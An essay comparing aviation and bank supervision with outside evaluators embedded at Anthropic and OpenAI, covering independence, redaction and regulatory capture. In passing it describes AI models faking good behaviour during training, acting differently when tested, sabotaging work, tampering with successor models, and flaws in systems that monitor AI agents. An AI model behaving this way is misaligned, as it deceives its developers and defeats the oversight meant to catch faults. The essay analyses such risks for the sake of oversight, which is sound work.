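The fault in the Alaska aircraft lay in how Boeing had built it, so better design approval wouldn't have prevented it. The FAA had done the final check itself, since it took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the aircraft was only a few months old. An inspector with no tie to Boeing can still fail to notice that bolts are missing behind a cabin wall, especially if the factory has no record that anyone removed them. The FAA responded by limiting 737 MAX production to 38 a month and sending more inspectors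 into the factories.

In 2022 the FAA had also taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for the 787 because of production quality problems. It began returning some of this work to Boeing in September 2025. For the next several months Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for both models in alternate weeks, and in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume the work in full. The agency said its inspectors and Boeing's had been making similar findings (Funk 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). By then the production limit had risen to 47 a month.

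Having Boeing's and the FAA's inspectors alternate weeks was a sensible test, and better than anything the FAA had done before it expanded delegation on the 737 MAX. If Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient, they should have found fewer problems than the FAA's did on similar aircraft. But they knew that the FAA was comparing them, so they may have been stricter than they would be after a few years of working alone. Even if the two groups' findings are similar, both may have overlooked the same fault, as the FAA's inspectors had overlooked the missing bolts.

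The decision covers only the final checks on individual aircraft and does not show whether Boeing's representatives would now tell the FAA about a problem like MCAS. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, said that government inspectors would have more time to look for defects earlier in production. That seems a good use of their time, since an inspector who is there when workers close a panel can see whether the bolts are in place.

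### What AI developers' own testers lack

AI developers also do most of the testing of their own models, for the similar reason that their staff know the models best. But no federal agency in the United States has appointed the employees who test frontier models to act on its behalf, so they work only for the developer. Outside evaluators placed inside a developer also have no power to approve or refuse a model for the government. Boeing's representatives, by contrast, had a formal duty to the FAA, although some interpreted it too narrowly.

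The FAA can also refuse to approve an aircraft or ground one already in service. A manufacturer can't sell an airliner without a type certificate, and the FAA grounded the 787 for more than three months and the 737 MAX for 20 months. The US and British centres that test AI models can't block a model's release or order its withdrawal. An employee who told either centre about a dangerous result would be relying on the developer to act on it. Without the power to refuse approval, delegation would add little to a developer's internal tests beyond official endorsement.

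Aviation had settled standards, built up over decades of accidents and investigations, so a representative could usually compare a design with a written rule. Even so, the Joint Authorities Technical Review team warned that an aircraft could meet every rule and still be unsafe, because the rules can't anticipate every way complex systems might interact. AI has far fewer agreed standards, and models' behavior is harder to predict than an aircraft's. A developer's employee acting for a regulator would have to decide what counts as safe and whether a model meets that standard, and the developer's interests could influence both decisions.

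A government that wanted to delegate AI testing could reasonably start from the FAA's original principle of delegating what is well understood and keeping what is new. That would leave fairly little to delegate. Developers could rerun established tests on a slightly modified model, for example, while officials dealt with new abilities, new training methods and any sign that a model behaves differently when it is being tested. The officials' tasks are also the ones governments find hardest to recruit for. The FAA was short of specialists too, and it responded by handing over work on MCAS that it had meant to keep.

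## Examiners stationed inside the firm: bank supervision

Boeing's representatives knew the company well, but Boeing controlled their careers. American bank regulators get inside knowledge by stationing their own employees in the largest banks, sometimes for years. When Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-like access in October 2026, it compared them to these resident examiners.

### What resident examiners see and what they can compel

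Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, oversees national banks, including most of the largest. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, oversees some state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, oversees the other state-chartered banks.

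The law requires a full on-site examination of each bank at least once every 12 months, though regulators can extend this to 18 months for smaller banks that meet certain conditions. At a large bank, examiners spread the work over the whole year, reading internal reports, meeting managers and picking particular products or controls to examine in depth. In March 2018 the OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, an average of 36 each, according to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

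According to the OCC (2014), resident examiners have "unrestricted, real-time access" to a bank's management information systems and can talk to its managers in person. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away because it dislikes their findings.

Examiners usually begin with a written demand that the bank fix a problem. The OCC calls this demand a Matter Requiring Attention. Senior staff and specialists review the findings before the bank gets them. If the problem is serious enough, the agency can issue a public order to stop a practice, or it can put the bank into receivership. No examiner can do any of this alone, so a bank gains less by winning one over.

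The agencies pay the examiners, but the OCC gets its money from fees on the banks it supervises. An examiner's pay doesn't rise with a bank's fees, so the fees matter mainly to the agency's leaders. A bank can sometimes change its charter and take its fees to another regulator, which gives those leaders a reason to avoid a reputation for harshness.

The OCC also restricts examiners' own ties to banks. They normally can't own shares in a commercial bank, and they can't take part in work on a former employer for two years. An examiner whose spouse works for a bank in any role can't work on any part of that bank's group.

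### Knowing one bank very well

An examiner who works in a bank every day learns who really makes the decisions and which reports managers take seriously. The examiner may also hear about a new line of business months before it shows up in the accounts. Harry Collins lost this kind of knowledge when he stopped spending time with the physicists.

The usual objection to stationing examiners inside a bank is that they come to like and trust the bankers. Examiners also depend on bankers for much of their information. An older GAO study, *Risk-Focused Bank Examinations*, described examiners following a large bank through management reports and meetings with its officials. Examiners can demand any report, but the bank's staff decide what most reports measure. If the bank doesn't measure a risk, the examiner may not notice that anything is missing.

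Spending many years at one bank can also make examiners less competent. The OCC (2013) had its work reviewed by senior supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore and a former International Monetary Fund official. They warned that these examiners had little to compare the bank with and might assume that its controls were adequate. The banks also asked examiners to tell them how other banks managed the same risks.

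### The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises many of the largest financial firms. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, what it should learn from the financial crisis, including why its supervisors had failed to act. Beim interviewed staff and found a culture in which people avoided conflict, looked for consensus and hesitated to contradict their managers. Some had seen problems but not pressed them. One manager told Beim that, within three weeks of starting the job, they had seen capture set in.

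Beim later told Congress that the New York Fed had suffered from a weak form of capture. It hadn't strictly enforced its requirements because it deferred to the firms it supervised, according to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017). Beim relied on interviews held after a crisis, when people may have remembered their doubts as stronger than they were, and he had no comparison group of supervisors who worked off site. But if the manager was right about the three weeks, moving examiners to a new bank every few years would do little to prevent capture.

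Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, seemed to be such an expert, according to ProPublica. The New York Fed placed her inside Goldman Sachs in November 2011 and fired her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which journalists made public in September 2014 (ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*).

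Some of the recordings concern a deal in which Goldman helped Santander, a Spanish bank, meet a European capital requirement by temporarily taking over shares that Santander held in its Brazilian business. In This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*, the New York Fed's most senior official inside Goldman calls the deal "legal but shady", so at least one resident examiner understood what was going on. The recordings show how carefully the examiners then discussed raising it with the bank.

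Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She claimed the New York Fed dismissed her for refusing to back down. In a statement quoted by PBS, the New York Fed said it had acted entirely on performance grounds. A judge threw out her lawsuit because the facts didn't fit the law she had sued under, and did not rule on who was right.

The recordings can't establish why she lost her job. They come from one examiner at one bank, and she chose when to record. But unlike Beim's interviews, they captured what examiners said at the time. They suggest that hiring an outspoken person may achieve little if that person's managers stay the same.

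In November 2014, shortly before a Senate hearing, the Federal Reserve Board announced a review of whether examiners' views were reaching senior officials, as ProPublica reported. The review found that decision-makers generally got the information they needed, but that some teams had too little support for their findings. At the Reserve Banks in New York and Richmond, the records were too thin for reviewers to tell how far teams had considered dissenting views. In 2016, the Fed's inspector general found that some managers encouraged open debate, while others forbade staff to deal with a bank unless the manager was present.

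The New York Fed then introduced a standard form for recording changes to findings, and the Richmond Fed began sending a note-taker to the meetings where staff debated them. Several New York Fed managers told GAO that record-keeping had improved. Better records make it harder to hide a dissenting view, but they don't include doubts that staff never voiced.

### How far the OCC moved its examiners out

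The international reviewers wanted the OCC to move most resident examiners into shared offices. Examiners assigned to different banks could then talk to each other, specialists could work on several banks, and the public would more readily believe that the OCC was independent. The reviewers accepted that working inside a bank made it easier to reach its managers and systems, and would have kept the practice on a much smaller scale.

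The reviewers also questioned the size of the teams. Some American banks had more than 100 dedicated examiners from the three agencies combined, while banks in some other large economies had fewer than ten. The reviewers knew of no evidence that supervision improved in proportion to the number of examiners once a team had reached some minimum size.

The reviewers came from countries whose big banks had survived the crisis well, but those countries also differed from the United States in their rules, mortgage markets and number of banks. The team spent a little over a week on site and interviewed people from only two large banks. Its advice to relocate examiners therefore rested on experience and judgement.

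In May 2014 the OCC agreed to reduce the number of examiners on site over time. It planned to expand a group of specialists who worked across banks, from 21 people to 100, partly by taking staff from resident teams. When reviewers returned in 2016, they reported that most examiners assigned to individual large banks still worked inside them (report for the OCC, 2016). More of the large-bank staff worked in shared offices, but mainly because the OCC had added specialists.

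The specialists had still made a difference by helping to plan examinations, and the reviewers thought the OCC had become better at spotting risks that affected several banks. Its examiners benefited from comparing banks even though most of the resident teams stayed where they were. The reviewers nevertheless urged the OCC to "redouble its efforts" to move the rest. The Federal Reserve was also moving staff off bank premises, partly to reduce cultural capture.

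### What happened when supervision became more distant or thinner

Economists have measured the effects of bigger changes than a move across town, mostly at small banks that never had resident examiners. Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela studied a federal regulator's closure of some of its field offices, comparing the banks those offices had supervised with similar banks in the same place at the same time. After a closure, the affected banks borrowed more relative to their capital and became more likely to fail.

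The comparison banks faced the same local economy, so a regional recession is an unlikely explanation. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of examiners' distance from banks, because the new office after a closure may also have less experienced staff or more banks to supervise.

John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied savings institutions, which mainly lend for housing, in five southern and south-western states. In 1983 the office that supervised these institutions moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas. Only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff went with it. Examinations fell from 261 in the year before the move to 173 two years later. Institutions in these states took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and their failures cost more.

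The move brought the office closer to the Texan institutions, so greater distance can't have harmed supervision there. The loss of experienced people and the fall in examinations are more likely causes. Texas also went through an oil boom and bust in the 1980s, so some of the losses would probably have happened under any supervisor.

These studies are good evidence that banks take more risk when overseers pay them less attention, but they don't show that examiners need to work inside the bank. A team could work in a shared office nearby, visit often and keep its access to the bank's systems, which is roughly what the international reviewers proposed.

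Another study gives some reason to worry about overseers who are too close to the firms they oversee. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so Sumit Agarwal and colleagues could compare how each rated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State supervisors are closer to local banks, but they also worry more about the local economy and often have fewer resources. The researchers found little sign that hopes of a job in banking explained the difference.

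Other overseers could use a fixed schedule like this to check for leniency, much as the FAA did when its inspectors alternated weeks with Boeing's.

### Rotation, employment bans and outside reviewers

Bank regulators have several rules meant to stop examiners from becoming too close to a bank. GAO found gaps in most of them.

| Safeguard | What it requires | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Heads of large-bank teams at the OCC and the Fed change banks after five years | OCC team leads below them can spend 20 years at one bank by changing subject after ten |
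| One-year employment ban | Senior examiners can't take a job with a bank they recently supervised | The Fed's ban leaves out people who lead reviews of several banks |
| Review of past work | The agency rereads the papers of an examiner who leaves for a bank they examined | The OCC's instructions were outdated and incomplete |
| Recusal | Examiners stay out of work involving a bank they have ties to | The OCC didn't make managers check for ties when assigning staff |
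| Reviews across banks | Staff from elsewhere examine the same issue at several banks | The Fed relied on manual conflict checks for some of these staff |

Agencies lose some knowledge of a bank when they rotate its examiners. If an examiner needs a year to learn a bank, a five-year posting leaves four years of fully informed work, or 80 per cent of the posting. A two-year posting would leave only 50 per cent. The international reviewers therefore wanted agencies to stagger the moves, so that each bank always had some examiners who knew it.

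GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) recommended that the FDIC rotate the case managers who oversee its large banks, because these managers play a key role in examinations and can stay with one bank indefinitely. The FDIC rejected the recommendation. GAO later repeated it, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

An examiner who breaks the employment ban can face a penalty of up to $250,000 and be barred from the whole industry for up to five years. But the ban covers few people, and it lets a senior examiner go straight to a competitor of the bank they supervised. With thousands of banks to work for, the ban still removes the most tempting conflict and does little harm to the examiner's career. A similar ban in AI would close off a much larger share of the jobs an evaluator might want.

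Examiners still often leave for jobs in banking. Between 2011 and July 2016, 198 examiners left the Fed's programme for supervising the largest financial firms. At least 80 went to the financial industry, including 37 to firms the programme supervised, and another 71 didn't say where they were going. At the OCC, 86 people reported leaving for a bank or similar firm between 2015 and 2017. Of these, 59 had heard about the job through personal connections or from bank officials who approached them.

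These figures show why it is worth rereading a departing examiner's papers. They don't show that anyone did a bank a favour, and studies of regulators' careers suggest that the prospect of a job can also encourage good work. A review might catch a finding that the examiner weakened without good reason, but it is much less likely to reveal a question they never asked.

GAO wanted the OCC to keep better records for the same reason. The OCC required teams to delete drafts of important documents and didn't make them record the internal debates behind major decisions. According to American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture*, the OCC replied that drafts served little purpose and made useful information harder to find. It rejected five of GAO's nine recommendations and accepted one. GAO criticised the FDIC in 2020 for not always documenting clearly how staff judged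 banks' progress on known problems, according to regreport.info's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020).

A draft is sometimes the only evidence that an examiner found a fault and a manager deleted the finding, though the OCC may be right that most drafts are useless. Without drafts, nobody can estimate the reporting rate.

GAO mostly checked whether the agencies had sensible rules and followed them. It didn't measure whether rotation or the employment ban made examiners stricter or more accurate, so the case for these safeguards still depends largely on reasoning about incentives.

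### Silicon Valley Bank: problems found and left open

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies, tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

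GAO found that supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had identified concerns about Silicon Valley Bank as early as 2018 but never took an enforcement action. When the bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a critical review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. It blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming and hadn't done enough about the weaknesses they did identify. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* summarised the second failure as acting too slowly once the problems were clear.

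The earlier formula for an evaluator's work stops once someone reports a fault. Silicon Valley Bank shows why a third factor matters:

share of faults corrected in time = d × r × a

Here a is the chance that the overseer gets a reported fault fixed before it does harm. Suppose examiners find 80 per cent of faults and report 90 per cent of those, but the agency gets only a quarter of the reported faults fixed in time. Then only 18 per cent of all faults are corrected. Perfect reporting would raise this to 20 per cent, while doubling a would raise it to 36 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

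Several things seem to have kept supervisors from acting sooner at Silicon Valley Bank. In a letter quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, Barr blamed a change in supervisory policy that had lowered standards. GAO pointed to missing rules. The Fed had no enforceable standards for bank governance and risk management, and it had never finished a rule on early intervention that Congress had required after the financial crisis. Without a fixed trigger, supervisors had to decide for themselves when to confront a bank that still looked profitable.

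Deference could have caused the same delay, and the public evidence doesn't clearly show whether the cause was deference or caution about weak legal grounds. The case is also a poor test of stationing examiners inside the firm, because the bank joined the Fed's programme for large banks only in 2021 and the pandemic kept many examiners at home.

### Fewer findings and fewer staff since 2025

Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as the Fed's vice chair for supervision in June 2025, argued instead that supervisors had spent too much time on paperwork and procedures, which distracted them from the plain financial risks that brought Silicon Valley Bank down. The number of open findings fits her argument as well as it fits Barr's. A bank and its supervisors may not know which of 31 problems could destroy the bank. The international reviewers had raised a similar concern in 2016, when they asked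 whether the OCC's many demands made it harder for banks to concentrate on important issues.

In late 2025 the Fed told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and to rely more on a bank's own internal auditors when checking whether the bank had fixed a problem. Bowman planned to cut the Federal Reserve Board's supervision and regulation staff by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed to reserve their formal demands mainly for practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. From January 2026 the OCC also dropped examination requirements for smaller banks that went beyond what the law demands.

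Fewer, more serious findings could speed up action because managers would have fewer to pursue and a stronger case for each. But the savings institutions supervised from Dallas show the danger of losing experienced staff quickly. Relying more on internal auditors also gives a bank more control over what its supervisors know. It may take years to learn which effect is larger, since a badly run bank can stay profitable until interest rates or the economy turn.

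An overseer of AI developers would also have to decide when a weakness in procedure is serious enough to act on. Before the testing accidents of summer 2026, an examiner who could object only to material harm might have had no grounds to demand better monitoring.

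## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, soon after those accidents, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its models and how it trains them. Amodei suggested METR for the job and cited bank supervision as a precedent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access on September 12.

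Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff, can look for problems that don't show up in a finished model. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), final tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. A lot also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this argument, but the summer's accidents support it.

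### Six METR employees at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR's team had started work. The six members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it can't veto what the team publishes.

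Giving up the veto was a real change. Five days later, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written under older terms that let Anthropic redact any part of the review or stop its publication. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers had worked from a single internal document, and METR changed only minor wording and clarified some points in response to Anthropic's comments.

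Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs. Expertise includes knowing how evaluations go wrong, for instance when a model fakes good behaviour because it thinks it is being trained. Independence means holding no equity in the company under evaluation and not depending on it financially or operationally. The equity rule is easy to check, but operational dependence is a matter of degree, since METR's team uses Anthropic's premises and machines and cannot work without the company's models.

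Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see this information and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

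### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own arrangements with four organisations on November 16, giving each a separate job. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI describes giving evaluators the access each evaluation needs, rather than general access to the company.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards such subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

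METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample saved versions of the model from different stages of training and read records of the model's attempts. Experience inside a developer seems most valuable for this kind of work. METR also expects to assess OpenAI's monitoring separately.

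In a six-week pilot starting in early December, Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's limits. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

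The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it look more like a contractor than an overseer, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which suggests it values its independence, but it is still awkward for an independent evaluator to assess a company that might buy it.

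| Term | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access to internal tools | A defined subject for each evaluator |
| Money | METR accepts none from AI companies | Transluce accepts none, but OpenAI pays for computing |
| Conflicts of interest | No equity in the company | Disclosure and cooling-off periods; OpenAI screens Transluce's staff |
| Publication | No veto | Evaluators publish, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
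| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can say when it mattered | Confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can say when it mattered |
| Ending access | Anthropic gives it voluntarily and could withdraw it | Apollo's and Transluce's pilots have fixed lengths; OpenAI decides on further access |

OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, in principles reported in September by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. The case for delay is weaker when evaluators find that a company has understated a risk, since secrecy then mainly protects the company.

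Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. Risks during internal use were a large part of the argument for embedding evaluators. The complete findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can also hear complaints about access and redactions. Paul Christiano is on the committee, so at least one member should understand the technical evidence, but the public would have to trust the committee to act on the findings.

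Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It had pledged in an accord with the White House to work with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots may well satisfy that pledge, but not the stronger one Altman made in September.

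Dismissing the pilots would be unfair, because Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 and METR will choose its own priorities within the training run it examines. But OpenAI chose that run, and the most worrying evidence might be in another.

### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

A few days after Amodei's pledge, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few people, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Anthropic had not yet set out the terms of METR's access, so Gyges was criticizing the idea and METR itself rather than the October agreement.

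METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges compared this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and concluded that METR would probably have to recuse itself.

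That conclusion goes further than the disclosure, because METR referred only to some of its staff, who could recuse themselves individually. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in each company assessment any conflict it hasn't removed. A shared workplace is harder to deal with this way because it affects everyone. People who have lunch with a developer's staff every week may come to share their assumptions, even without close friendships.

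Gyges is right that METR uses developers' models for free, and it does so for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Falling out with a developer could therefore disrupt much more than a single assessment. The funding links are weaker. METR takes no money from developers or their employees, so any financial connection would have to come through donors with interests or friends in the industry.

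The outside evaluators are few compared with bank examiners. METR's whole staff of about 35 is roughly the size of the OCC's average team for one large bank, and the six people at Anthropic would make up a sixth of such a team. They have fewer subjects to cover than a bank's examiners do, but they are also covering OpenAI, and Apollo's six people will together do only two person-years of work over the four months.

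Anthropic's October terms answered part of the complaint about authority, because the company gave up its power to block a report. The day before the announcement, METR had published *Our approach to risk assessment*, which it cites as the basis for two rights it had in its next assessment of Anthropic. It could disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. These rights make it harder for a company to suppress evidence secretly. They don't stop the company from ending the arrangement, so Gyges's point about revocable access, the most important in the essay, still stands.

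Not everyone accepts the evaluators' own standards of independence either. Transluce will document its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it can't account for an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

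Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented evaluator who helped found the company he is evaluating. During the work, his sister, who still runs the company, offers him a job at four times his salary. The example is exaggerated, but studies of patent examiners and credit-rating analysts found that they favoured firms that later hired them. The lack of a rule about job offers is therefore a more serious gap than the lack of a rule about past jobs. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, which could partly fill this gap if they are long enough.

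### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR's reports are better evidence of how willing it is to criticise than its staff's friendships are. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic argues in its risk reports that the danger from its current models is low, and METR checks whether the evidence supports that argument.

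In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work, and found the evidence generally clear. Its May review was much harsher on a different report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this claim, and found significant problems in a few areas, including the rigour of the analysis.

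Much of the May criticism concerned a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Its own earlier research had also found that people answer such questions unreliably. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it. A competent social scientist who had never trained a model could have found most of the survey's faults, if given access to it.

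METR had seen more than the public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had given it five passages missing from the published report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR then used this material to criticise the company, which suggests it was not thoroughly captured, since a captured organisation would probably have been gentler.

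METR has also criticised the companies' security. It attacked their systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic, which it reported in March. It reported more at OpenAI in October, after working with someone from the nonprofit Redwood Research.

The November reports came from the team with employee-like access and concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors may improve them faster than anyone can check. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic had said that its research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with what METR found in the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be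 too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly have passed two.

METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that the factor was 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but it would have led readers to think the company was further from the threshold than the private figures implied. Only someone who had seen both the statement and the figures could have pointed this out.

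In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold meant to give early warning, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed. This disagreement is useful because it shows that METR didn't accept all of the company's reasoning just because it accepted the reassuring conclusion.

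METR's record is good evidence that it will criticise Anthropic on matters of this size, but it doesn't show how METR would behave if it found a high risk in a model that Anthropic badly wanted to use. Both sides would then have much more to lose, and the pressure to find a milder reading of the evidence would be much greater. Published reviews also can't show the questions that METR's staff never asked, or the doubts they dropped after talking with people they liked.

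### The evidence that readers can't see

The November assessment is much weaker as a way for the public to check Anthropic. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated purpose was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

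Anthropic's reason is plausible. Data on which uses of AI speed up research would be valuable to a competitor, and a faster competitor might be a danger in itself. Information shared with evaluators can also be stolen. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. But Anthropic's reason applies to almost anything worth knowing about how a company automates its research. Its redactions may have covered only a few kinds of information, but they removed most of what mattered on this subject.

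METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Readers might not have lost much if the evidence had been clear, but the conclusion rests on judgement, which is where friendship or shared assumptions would have the most influence. Readers know what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but not whether another competent team would have concluded the same.

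Deeper access may make this worse. Anthropic redacted nothing when Jurkovic and colleagues worked from one document in October, but it redacted a great deal when the embedded team saw far more. An evaluator with more confidential information can reach sounder conclusions, but readers must take a larger share of them on trust. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, had a similar limit because each company received a private report and decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

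A few weeks before Anthropic announced the team, METR's Ajeya Cotra warned about this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Her personal view was that talk of auditing and verifying was premature, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. If evaluators keep the evidence to themselves, the field can't develop such methods. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody outside the two organisations can repeat an analysis of redacted data.

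I would still rather have METR's November assessment than not. Without it, the public would have had only Anthropic's August wording.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator learns a lot from conversations with staff, who know which tests people trust and which warnings managers ignored. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned such conversations. NPR reported that Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

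OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

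Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. An employee who helps investigators may well pass on something the company had good reason to keep secret. A company may also interpret a vague rule strictly when it dislikes what an employee has said. The public facts don't prove that self-policing is dangerous, although Koch (2026), who works to help AI whistleblowers speak out, took the dismissals as proof of this in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

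The effect on other staff doesn't depend much on who is right. Someone at OpenAI who is thinking of telling METR about a problem now knows that a colleague whose job was to talk to METR lost that job, reportedly in part because of how they did it. Many people would decide to say less. Clear written rules about what staff may tell an evaluator would help, because cautious employees are currently safest saying nothing.

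OpenAI's pilots do have rules, but those rules protect the company better than the employee. If someone who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

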